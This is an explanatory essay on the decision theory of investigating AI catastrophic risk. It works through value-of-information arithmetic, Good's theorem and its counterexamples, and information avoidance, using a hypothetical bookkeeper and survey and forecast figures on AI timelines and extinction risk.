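# Whether to investigate a possibly catastrophic risk, and how to plan once you have: the case of AI

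## The choice to look or not to look

Whether to investigate a possibly catastrophic risk is a question in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. It comes up in practice when someone hears of a danger and could learn more about it with modest effort, but suspects that doing so will be unpleasant or useless. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a prominent case. Some people who build or study it warn that within years or decades it may take over most paid work or kill very large numbers of people. Other specialists regard these warnings as guesswork.

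A thirty-five-year-old bookkeeper with a steady job and some savings might have a vague idea that AI could be very dangerous. She can spend a few evenings finding out whether the idea is well founded, or spend them on something else. If she looks, she may have to rethink her pension, her training and perhaps whether to have children. Otherwise she carries on with plans based on an assumption she has never examined, that the next thirty years will look roughly like the last thirty.

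### Credence, expected value, signals and updating

Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bookkeeper's credence that AI will do her work more cheaply than she can within ten years is 0.1. A retraining course costs $10,000 and would bring her an extra $60,000 in earnings if AI takes over bookkeeping, and nothing if it does not. The course's expected value is 0.1 × $60,000 − $10,000 = −$4,000, so she should not take it.

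A signal is the result of an investigation, and it may be right or wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper's reading leads her to one of two verdicts, "threatened" or "safe". Among people whose jobs AI will take, 80% reach "threatened", but so do 30% of those whose jobs it will not take. Updating means changing one's credence by as much as the signal warrants. Out of 1,000 bookkeepers in her position, 100 will lose their jobs to AI, and 80 of them will reach "threatened", as will 270 of the other 900. That verdict is right for 80 of the 350 people who reach it, so if she reaches it, her credence that AI will take her job should rise from 0.1 to 80/350, or about 0.23. If she reaches "safe", it should fall to 20/650, or about 0.03.

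At a credence of 0.23, the course has an expected gain of about $3,700, so she should take it. Her threshold credence, the point at which she should switch plans, is one in six, where the expected earnings just cover the fee.

Before she starts reading, the two possible results average out to the credence she already has: a 35% chance of ending at 0.23 and a 65% chance of ending at 0.03 come to 0.1. If she is sure the reading will alarm her, she should already be more alarmed. AI forecasters break this rule fairly often. They express their views as timelines, which show how a person's credence is spread over the dates when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The post *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026* follows several forecasters. In 2025 only one of them moved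 to an earlier date, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Common evidence can explain a shared move. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi explains the further revisions of November 2026 less charitably, saying that many of these people were catching up on evidence they should have taken in months before.

### Three things in one word

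Someone who says she is worried about AI may mean that she thinks a disaster is probable, that the thought of one distresses her, or that she ought to do something about it. A nervous airline passenger thinks a crash is very unlikely but still feels great dread, which is the distress of expecting a bad outcome, whether or not it happens. She has no good reason to cancel her trip. Many smokers feel little dread although the danger is large, and they have strong reason to quit.

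Among AI researchers, too, giving disaster a high probability evidently does not settle what a person most worries about or wants done. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed them since 2016, published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian press, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Yet when asked which developments of the next thirty years gave cause for substantial or extreme concern, 83% picked the spread of false information and 46% a powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly on what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster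 pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one.

### Four outcomes to plan for

The bookkeeper cannot plan for "AI" as such. She has four outcomes to keep apart, because they reward different preparations.

- **Catastrophe.** AI kills a large share of humanity, or people lose for good the power to run their own affairs. Money put aside for later buys little or nothing, though the years before still count.
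- **Abundance.** AI does most of the work and the proceeds reach ordinary people, through cheap goods, public payments or shares in the companies. Private savings matter less than she expected.
- **Displacement without abundance.** Displacement means losing one's earning power because AI does the work more cheaply. In this outcome the gains go to somebody else, and a person with savings is far better off than one without.
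- **Slow change.** AI spreads about as gradually as earlier technologies did, careers last, and the usual advice on pensions holds.

Catastrophe and abundance both weaken the case for saving, while displacement without abundance strengthens it. So believing that AI will have enormous effects, without a view on who will gain, gives her almost no basis for deciding how much to put into her pension. The outcomes may also come in sequence, with some years of displacement before catastrophe or abundance.

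It would be a mistake to plan for only one of the four, and informed people seldom do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good results from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

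The size of the change is also uncertain. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores expert predictions, asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The remaining 30% or so went to the rank of the credit card or lower, which would mean slow change.

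### What informed people expect at the end of 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best of them and have no AI. It puts the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

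The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more demanding question in April and May. It asked its experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting, gave 2047 as the middle date. These dates all assume that it happens this century. Including the experts' 20% chance that it does not, their overall probabilities are roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

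AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed for the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey. In the newer survey, researchers also gave 2098 as the year by which there is an even chance that every occupation could be automated. The two questions sound nearly alike, so the 56-year gap between the answers is a reason to be cautious about all such dates. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

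The AI Futures group changed its forecasts mostly because of one report. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. On 5 November it estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, largely because AI was doing part of the work. The group's own model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by now at less than 4%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward the forecast date at which AI could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman researcher has now moved from about 2030 to 2027.

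Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the most important data as proprietary, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure on itself, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Even thezvi, who is thoroughly alarmed, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But the slower forecasters have a poor recent record too. The institute's experts expected the best model to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR recorded 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months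 of the year left. A 2027 date is a serious possibility but hardly the expected outcome.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more widely, and so do the questions behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute asked nearly the same question of its human experts and four leading AI models, which it considers about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, surveyed 272 experts using a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, on the chance that everyone dies.

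| Source | Who answered | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
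| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm at the lower bar, within five years | Above 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| Harford | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

If the bookkeeper is no safer than the average person, the panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 implies at least a one in 500 chance that she will die in such an event. Hubinger's figure implies a chance of more than one in ten, and much sooner.

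Some critics think she should not use any of these numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because, as he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many of the questions took the "existential-risk perspective" for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar results. This is evidence that no single loaded phrase produced the results, but the questionnaire as a whole could still be slanted.

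A more basic objection is that nobody has a validated method for estimating the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished this year with a new introduction, argues that such figures come from no validated model and make intuitions look more precise than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 with a warning about AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible estimate. Part of the essay's argument concerns governments, which have to justify what they impose on the public, whereas the bookkeeper doesn't have to justify her pension plan to anyone. She has to plan around some probability, and ignoring the question in effect means assuming one near zero, which has no validated method behind it either.

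### Three positions, and where they part

One position is that she should find out what she can before choosing a plan, since on the standard theory free information never makes a rational chooser worse off in expectation. The opposite position is that she may decline to look, because the inquiry is likely to take up her time, disturb her peace of mind and give her nothing she can use. Psychologists and economists call this information avoidance, declining to learn something that is available free or nearly free. The remaining position is to defer to people judged better informed, as she presumably does already about vaccines and the safety of bridges.

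Much of the disagreement is about whether bad news harms the person who receives it. If a credence of 0.23 would keep her awake for a year, that dread counts against looking, along with the evenings it would take. The dread might be mild or brief, or she might already feel it because of the vague idea she started with. This is an empirical question, and psychologists have evidence on it.

They also disagree about whether a layperson can learn anything by inquiring. Her reading changed her credence only because "threatened" came up more often among people whose jobs really were in danger. If it had come up equally often among the others, her credence would have stayed at 0.1 however long she read. Because specialists disagree so widely, she may doubt that a few evenings of reading can do more than lead her to repeat the views of whichever specialist she happens to read. Those who favour deference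 press this doubt hardest, but they have the awkward problem of choosing whom to defer to, since the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute would give her very different numbers.

It also matters whether the answer would change any decision. It plainly could change her decision about the retraining course, for which her threshold is one in six. She is well above that on the AI Futures forecast, and somewhere near it on the institute's panel's estimate of roughly 20% by 2039 for all office occupations together, though bookkeeping could go earlier than the rest. For catastrophe, it is harder to name a decision that she would make differently at 2% and at 10%, and if there is none, even a very accurate estimate is of no practical use to her. An inquiry that finds nothing out or bears on no decision is worth nothing, however calmly she takes the news, whereas a useful enough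 answer can be worth the dread it causes.

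## The case for looking: what information is worth

A friend urging the bookkeeper to read up on AI risk can argue that her conclusion would help her plan, even if she can do little about the danger. If she investigates sensibly, she is much more likely to end up alarmed if the danger is real than if it isn't, so her conclusion would be evidence about the years she is planning for. The friend can give this reply if she objects that neither answer would do her any good, because she would either be frightened of something she can do little about or have given up her evenings to learn that she can carry on as before.

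This reply assumes that her reading will depend more on the facts than on her friends' opinions, and people who favour deference doubt that. It can hold even if she can do nothing about AI itself. For example, a forty-year-old man's mother died of an untreatable inherited disease, and he has an even chance of having it too. If he does, it will disable him in his fifties. He is saving to travel when he retires at sixty-five. A test cannot cure him, but if the result is bad he can travel now, while he is able to, and if it is good he can keep saving. Without the test, he has to choose the same plan whether or not he has the disease. If he would live the same way whatever the result, the test would not help him plan, although he might still want to know.

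Unlike a genetic test, which is rarely wrong, an amateur's inquiry into AI may well reach the wrong answer, so it takes some arithmetic to see whether the inquiry is worth making.

### The value of an inquiry that may be wrong

Here "upheaval" means that AI ends ordinary careers within the next fifteen years, whether the result is catastrophe, abundance or displacement. Grouping these outcomes keeps the arithmetic short. The bookkeeper gives upheaval a probability of 0.2. Under her ordinary plan, she stays in her job, pays into her pension and leaves the things she most wants to do until later. Under an adapted plan, she retrains, keeps more of her savings accessible and does some of those things sooner.

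On an invented scale of how well her life goes, the ordinary plan scores 100 without upheaval and 20 with it, while the adapted plan scores 85 and 50. At a 0.2 credence in upheaval, the ordinary plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, and the adapted plan has 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78. If she has to choose now, she should keep to the ordinary plan.

Adapting loses her 15 points if no upheaval comes and gains her 30 if one does. The expected loss and gain are equal when upheaval is half as likely as no upheaval, so her threshold credence is 1/3.

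Now suppose she can read about AI before choosing. Her reading will alarm her with probability 0.7 if upheaval is coming and with probability 0.2 if it is not. Otherwise it will reassure her.

| What happens | Probability | Ordinary plan | Adapted plan | Read, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheaval, and she is alarmed | 0.14 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Upheaval, and she feels reassured | 0.06 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
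| No upheaval, and she is alarmed | 0.16 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| No upheaval, and she feels reassured | 0.64 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Expected value | | 84 | 78 | 85.8 |

The probability of alarm is 0.30, and 0.14 of that comes from cases with upheaval, so if the bookkeeper is alarmed, her credence in upheaval should be 0.14/0.30, or about 0.47. That is above her threshold, so she should adapt. If she is reassured, her credence should be 0.06/0.70, or about 0.09, and she should keep to the ordinary plan. Reading first has an expected value of 85.8, which is 1.8 more than choosing now.

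The gain is small because more than half of all alarms are false, and each false alarm lowers her outcome by 15 points. False alarms reduce the expected value by 2.4 points, while true alarms add 4.2. If she could learn whether upheaval was coming, she would adapt exactly when she should, and her expected value would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 points to her, which is the most any inquiry could be worth.

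The friend's argument needs a small correction, because alarm has to be enough likelier with upheaval to change the bookkeeper's plan. She starts with a 0.2 probability of upheaval, so alarm takes her past her threshold only if it is more than twice as likely with upheaval as without it. If her reading would alarm her with probability 0.7 when upheaval is coming and 0.5 when it isn't, alarm would be evidence of upheaval, but it would raise her probability only to about 0.26. She would keep to the ordinary plan whatever she read, so the reading would be worth nothing to her.

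Whether an inquiry can change someone's plan also depends on her starting credence in upheaval. With the original error rates, it can do so only if that credence lies between 1/8 and 4/7. Below that range, even an alarm would leave her under the threshold, and above it, even reassurance would leave her over it. A bookkeeper who started at 0.4 would already be adapting, with an expected value of 71. Reassurance would lower her credence to 0.2 and return her to the ordinary plan, so reading first would raise her expected value to 74.6. That gain of 3.6 points is twice the calmer woman's, and all of it comes from the cases in which she is reassured. Looking can therefore be worthwhile even if it finds nothing terrible.

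### Why free information helps on average

The result in the example holds generally, and the proof is short. If information is free and some other conditions hold, choosing after seeing it is on average at least as good as choosing now.

If she had to choose now, the bookkeeper would pick the ordinary plan. She can split its expected value according to what her reading might show. The plan is worth about 62.7 after an alarm and about 93.1 after reassurance. Weighted by the probabilities of those results, 0.3 and 0.7, the two values add up to the plan's overall expected value of 84.

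Now suppose she can choose again after each result. After an alarm, the adapted plan is worth about 68.7, compared with 62.7 for the ordinary plan. After reassurance, the ordinary plan is still best, at 93.1. Her new choice can't be worse than the old one by her own estimate, because the old plan is still available and she picks the best. Since the weights on the two results are the same as before, the average can't go down either, so the expected value of reading first is at least 84. It is higher than 84 only if some result with a real chance of occurring makes a different plan better than the one she would have followed anyway.

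In symbols, write P(s) for the probability of a signal s, and V(a, s) for the expected value of plan a once that signal has come in. Then

Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ V(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × V(a, s).

On the left she picks the best plan for each signal and then averages, while on the right she averages first and has to pick one plan for all the signals. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of these operations.

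The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse choice in a single case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so he stays in. Then he learns, truly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes, finds it windy, and gets 6 when he could have had 8. He was still right to want the information, because sun was just as likely and would have given him 14. Similarly, the bookkeeper has a 16% chance of adapting when she had no need to.

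She also doesn't have to know yet which decisions she will face. Her employer may offer her redundancy in three years, or she may have the chance of a long lease. Pettigrew shows that the result still holds under this kind of uncertainty, provided that when a decision comes up, she takes into account whatever she can learn about the world from the fact that she faces it.

### Who found it

Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, a British statistician who published a brief proof in 1967. Rudolf Carnap had held that one should judge probabilities on all the evidence one has. Good was responding to the question of why one should use all of it, if a probability based on half the evidence is correct given that half. He answered that a person who wants the best expected result does better, on average, by using the rest too.

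The statistician Leonard Savage had already proved it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and thought it almost obvious. His reason, quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, was that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Economists tend to cite David Blackwell, who in 1951 compared experiments by how useful they are to people making decisions.

The earliest published version is by Janina Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, who proved the result in *Mind* in 1931, in an article on why we prefer probabilities relative to many data. She also proved the more general result that one free inquiry is at least as good as another if it would teach you everything the other would and more. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, argues that later writers have neglected her.

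Frank Ramsey wrote the idea down in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. According to Skyrms, Ramsey showed that learning a relevant fact has positive value even if it only makes something more or less probable, rather than settling whether it is true. (In his setting the best action shifts a little with every change in probability, so the change doesn't have to cross a threshold to matter.) The bookkeeper can only get evidence of this kind, because she can't find out whether upheaval is coming, only whether a few evenings' reading leaves her alarmed.

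### Nobody can expect to be more alarmed on average

Before she reads, the bookkeeper has a 30% chance of ending with a credence of 0.47 and a 70% chance of ending with 0.09. As in the retraining example, the weighted average is her present credence, here 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2. This always holds, because the probability of an alarm times her credence after it is the probability that she is alarmed and upheaval comes. The same calculation for reassurance gives the probability that she is reassured and upheaval comes, and the two add up to the probability that upheaval comes at all.

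So a person's expected later credence equals her present credence. She may well expect to change her mind, but she cannot consistently expect the change to go one way on average. The bookkeeper will most likely come away calmer than she went in, but this is balanced by the fact that her credence will change by more if she is alarmed instead.

Somebody who says "if I read about this I know I'll end up more frightened" may think the evidence for danger is strong and she hasn't seen it yet, in which case she should raise her credence today. Or she may think the literature would frighten anybody, whatever the truth, in which case she should discount her alarm when it comes. Or she may mean that she will feel more dread, which can rise on average even though credence can't.

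Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, describes people who seem to break the rule. When a company releases a new system, such as GPT-4, many people who were not worried about AI try it and become much more worried. This makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they learned something else unexpected, such as that concerned experts were quitting their jobs. But people who could see better systems coming had no reason to wait for them before worrying.

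The rule applies to what the bookkeeper can expect now, when she doesn't know whether upheaval is coming. Someone who did know could predict which way reading would tend to move her credence. It will end at 0.35 on average if upheaval is coming, and at 0.16 if it isn't. These figures illustrate the friend's argument. Reading tends to move her towards the truth, but she can't say in advance which way that is because she doesn't know what is coming.

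### When free information does harm

Reading always takes time that could be spent on something else. Pettigrew accounts for this by comparing the expected value of inquiring with that of each alternative. He subtracts from the gain only the drawbacks of getting the information itself. In the example, the bookkeeper should read if the gain of 1.8 points, minus any dread the reading brings, is more than she would get from spending the evenings another way.

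Other exceptions are less obvious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes four cases in which a person should turn down free information. In one, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you prefer the novel for its suspense. You can first read a summary that names the villain. If you do, you will enjoy the novel less, so you will choose the biography and have a duller evening than if you hadn't looked. This is true whoever the villain is, because knowing the name spoils the book. Savage's remark that one may always ignore an observation doesn't help here, since you can't unlearn the name.

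Some people who read about AI will be in this position. A woman halfway through a long apprenticeship as a violin maker might love the work partly because she pictures herself doing it at seventy. A few weeks of reading might persuade her that she probably won't be. She may still be right to finish the apprenticeship, so her plan wouldn't change, but she would enjoy it less. The theorem covers only how information affects her choices, so this loss of enjoyment has to be counted separately.

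Testing something can also use it up. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. In another of Schwarz's cases, deciding to look is itself evidence about the outcome. You can take a black box or a white one, and you can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you look, you will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box. By your current estimate, that box has only an even chance of containing $1, so the expected payoff from looking is 50 cents.

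The two remaining cases also involve somebody who predicts your choice. In the first, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without any information, and a bystander hands you a note that names the winning box and is 90% reliable. Without the note, you would get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and one time in ten you will pick the empty box. Schwarz's last case is based on Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Some philosophers think you should judge an act by what it would be evidence for. On that view, you should take only the closed box and refuse a free look inside it. If you looked, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and a person who does that has almost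 certainly found the closed box empty.

These cases matter a good deal to the theory of choice, although philosophers who think you should judge an act only by what it brings about would take both of Newcomb's boxes and have no objection to looking. The cases hardly matter to the bookkeeper, because nobody is shaping the future of AI according to a prediction of whether she will read about it, and her reading won't make upheaval come sooner or later. If what she read led her to campaign or change her vote, that might have a tiny effect, but it would come through her choices, which the theorem allows for.

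More realistically, other people can react to what she knows. Wheeler describes a game in which two players each get 2 if neither knows the true state of the world. If one of them learns it, and the other knows that she has, the informed player gets at most 1.5, because the other now protects himself against her. Similarly, used-car buyers won't pay the price of a good car if they think the dealer knows which cars are bad. Suppose the bookkeeper owned a share in her firm and wanted to sell it. A buyer who heard that she had spent the winter studying AI might wonder why she was selling, and offer less. She might then prefer not to know, and to be able to show that she doesn't. But most of her decisions, such as how to divide her savings or whether to retrain, involve no such opponent.

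The theorem also fails for someone who won't act sensibly on what she learns. Skyrms notes that the proof depends on the chooser being certain that she will update correctly and then pick the best option. His examples of people who can't be certain of this are a prisoner about to receive a brain worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then does the worst thing available.

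Panic is a more likely danger. Suppose an alarmed bookkeeper would quit her job and spend her savings. Doing so is worth 50 if upheaval comes, no better than the adapted plan, and only 40 if it doesn't. If she were sure to panic after an alarm, reading would lower her expected value from 84 to 78.6. Reading breaks even if her chance of panicking is one in four. Above that, she should leave the subject alone or keep herself from acting on her first fright, for instance by promising her sister to change nothing for six months.

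Learning something true can also leave you worse off if you take it at face value. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you it is "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he will tell you it is "teal or ochre". You are offered a bet that pays 3 if it is teal and loses 2 if not. Before hearing his answer, you would refuse the bet, because it loses money on average. But if you use his answer only to rule out the colour he leaves out, you will think teal an even chance whichever answer he gives, and you will bet. On average, you therefore do worse than if you hadn't asked.

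Your credence in teal was certain to rise from a third to a half, which breaks the rule about expected later credence, so something has gone wrong. You can avoid this by updating on the fact that he gave this answer, taking into account when he would have given it. You would then know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre. This mistake is easy to make when reading about AI, because writers choose which true things to report. If a newsletter prints the most alarming true story of the week, and there is one every week, its appearance should not change the bookkeeper's credence. A reader who takes each story at face value will become steadily more alarmed, as she could have predicted at the start.

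### Cautious choosers and vague credences

This assumes that the bookkeeper judges plans by expected value and can put a single number on her credence. Some philosophers think a rational person doesn't have to do either, and the theorem can fail without those assumptions.

A natural way to reach the theorem is through Savage's sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would buy if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting to find out. The same reasoning applies to free information. Whatever the bookkeeper learns, she will then think the plan she picks is at least as good as the one she would have followed without looking, so she should want to look now.

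Many people's choices do not fit the principle. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a lottery with 100 tickets, of which you hold one. You can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on the last ten. Many would take the certain million. Now suppose tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing whatever you choose, and you can have either £1 million on the last eleven tickets or £5 million on the last ten. Here many would choose the chance of £5 million. But if someone with both preferences learned that her ticket was among the last eleven, the two choices would be identical. If she would then gamble, she has a reason not to find out before the first choice, because learning it would make her give up the certain million she now prefers. If she would then take the million, she has a reason not to find out before the second,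 because learning it would make her give up the chance of £5 million she now prefers.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility is one of several that count such preferences as rational. It allows a person to give bad outcomes extra weight. The person starts with a plan's worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. With squared probabilities, the ordinary plan is worth 20 + 0.8² × 80 = 71.2 to the bookkeeper and the adapted plan is worth 50 + 0.8² × 35 = 72.4, so she adapts without reading anything.

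The poor inquiry from earlier alarms with probability 0.7 if upheaval is coming and 0.5 if it is not. If reassured, she would return to the ordinary plan, and there is a 6% chance that the reassurance would be false and leave her with 20. She weighs that possibility so heavily that reading first is worth only 71.3 to her, and she should decline. With the better inquiry of the main example, reading first is worth about 75.1 and she should accept. A very cautious person can therefore have a reason to avoid reading about AI, but in this example only when the reading is bad at telling danger from safety. That reason is fear of false comfort, so it doesn't justify avoiding the subject because it might be alarming.

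Credences can also be vague. Wheeler says he would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup, but might not sell one he already had for less than 90. His credence is in effect a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Many people who have read a little about AI would probably say, similarly, that they have no idea how good any of the forecasters are.

Suppose the bookkeeper's credence in upheaval is exactly 0.2, and an analyst is about to announce whether he expects it. She thinks the chance that he is right could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If he says upheaval is coming, her credence should be about 0.69 if that chance is 0.9 and about 0.03 if it is 0.1. If he says it is not coming, the two figures swap. So whatever he says, her credence changes from exactly 0.2 to a range from about 0.03 to 0.69.

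Her choice then depends on her rule for handling a range of credences. One cautious rule is to pick the plan with the highest expected value at the least favourable credence in the range. At 0.69 the ordinary plan is worth about 45 and the adapted plan about 61, so she would adapt after either announcement. Before listening, however, she values carrying on at 84 and adapting at 78. She therefore expects to lose 6 points by listening, as much as perfect information would have gained her, and she should pay to have the radio switched off.

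She could avoid this problem by settling on an average figure for the analyst's reliability. If she chose 0.5, neither announcement would move her from 0.2 and she would keep her plan. She could also decide beforehand to ignore him, if she trusts herself to stick to that decision. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to vague credences under the plausible theories of how to choose with them. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that much depends on how one treats a series of choices. They prefer theories that permit a person to avoid free evidence to theories that sometimes require her to avoid it. If they are right, a bookkeeper who has no idea whom to believe about AI can rationally either listen to a free forecast or turn it down.

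## The case for not looking

A plainer reason for leaving AI alone is that reading about it might make a person miserable and do no good. Kirsten gives this reason in *I don't want to talk about AI*, an essay from her blog EA Lifestyles, also posted on the forum LessWrong. She belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often discuss the dangers of AI. She has no opinion on the subject, which is unusual in her circles, and doesn't plan to form one.

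Her argument starts from honesty. She wants to be open to changing her mind, but she thinks this works only if other people don't punish her for the result. To think clearly about a question, a person has to be able to live with every possible answer. Otherwise they will rationalize their way to the answer they wanted.

Kirsten sees no conclusion about AI that she would welcome. If she concluded that the world would end in ten years, she would find it very depressing, especially if she could do little to help. If she concluded that AI was not much of a risk, she would have spent a long time studying it and would end up disagreeing with people who care about it a great deal. She says she could make life easy by memorising two or three sentences from a well-regarded blogger and reciting them when asked. She would rather tell people at parties that she has never really thought about it, and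 offer them another drink.

Some readers backed her. One wrote that nobody should feel obliged to form a view, and that people should think much about AI only if they want to, or if it seems useful and they can do it without distress. Another doubted that her inquiry would be worth much, and compared it to asking someone to research the historical truth about Jesus when she has no gift for history and knows she would lose all her friends if she reached the wrong answer. A third thought this exaggerated, because friends who already put up with her having no view are unlikely to drop her over an unwelcome one.

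The point about honesty is sound but limited. If fear of her friends' disapproval determines what Kirsten concludes, she will learn nothing about the danger from her reading. But this is a problem only for people with such friends, and the bookkeeper may not have any. As a partial remedy, one commenter suggested that people should feel free to learn about a subject without intending to change their minds, which would make it easier to change them later. Kirsten could, for example, read for a month without telling anyone.

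Her other point, that both answers are unpleasant, doesn't matter in the theory behind the case for looking. If the world is going to end in ten years, it will end whether or not she has read about it. The unpleasantness matters only if her feelings in the meantime are counted too.

### When people feel their expectations

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the theory of expected value to include what people feel while they wait for an outcome. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, used their approach to try to explain why people with suspicious symptoms put off seeing a doctor even though early treatment might save them, and why some people at high risk of an inherited cancer turn down a free genetic test.

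His patient lives through two periods. Her mood in the first depends on the health she expects in the second, which her condition and treatment will determine. A free diagnosis would let her choose the right treatment. On average, it would not raise or lower her opinion of her condition, just as reading does not change the bookkeeper's average credence. It could still lower her average mood if bad news would hurt her more than equally good news would please her. Kőszegi calls such a patient information-averse.

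Write u(h) for how she feels when she expects health h, and s for the best health her condition allows. Write l for what she loses if the treatment doesn't suit the condition, and E for the average over all the conditions she might have. If she stays away from the doctor, she feels u(E[s − l]). If she goes, she gets the right treatment and loses nothing, so on average she feels E[u(s)]. She stays away when

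u(E[s − l]) > E[u(s)].

Kőszegi gives a reason to think that many people are information-averse. People who enjoy finding out about their health keep doing so until they stop enjoying it. For most people who have stopped looking, then, further news would hurt on balance.

In his model, the patient will see the doctor, however frightened she is, if guesswork would leave her worse off on average than the worst diagnosis would with proper treatment. The bookkeeper's situation does not meet this condition, because carrying on in ignorance is worth 84 points to her, and the adapted plan would give her only 50 if she learned the worst, that upheaval is certain. Strong enough fear could therefore keep her from looking.

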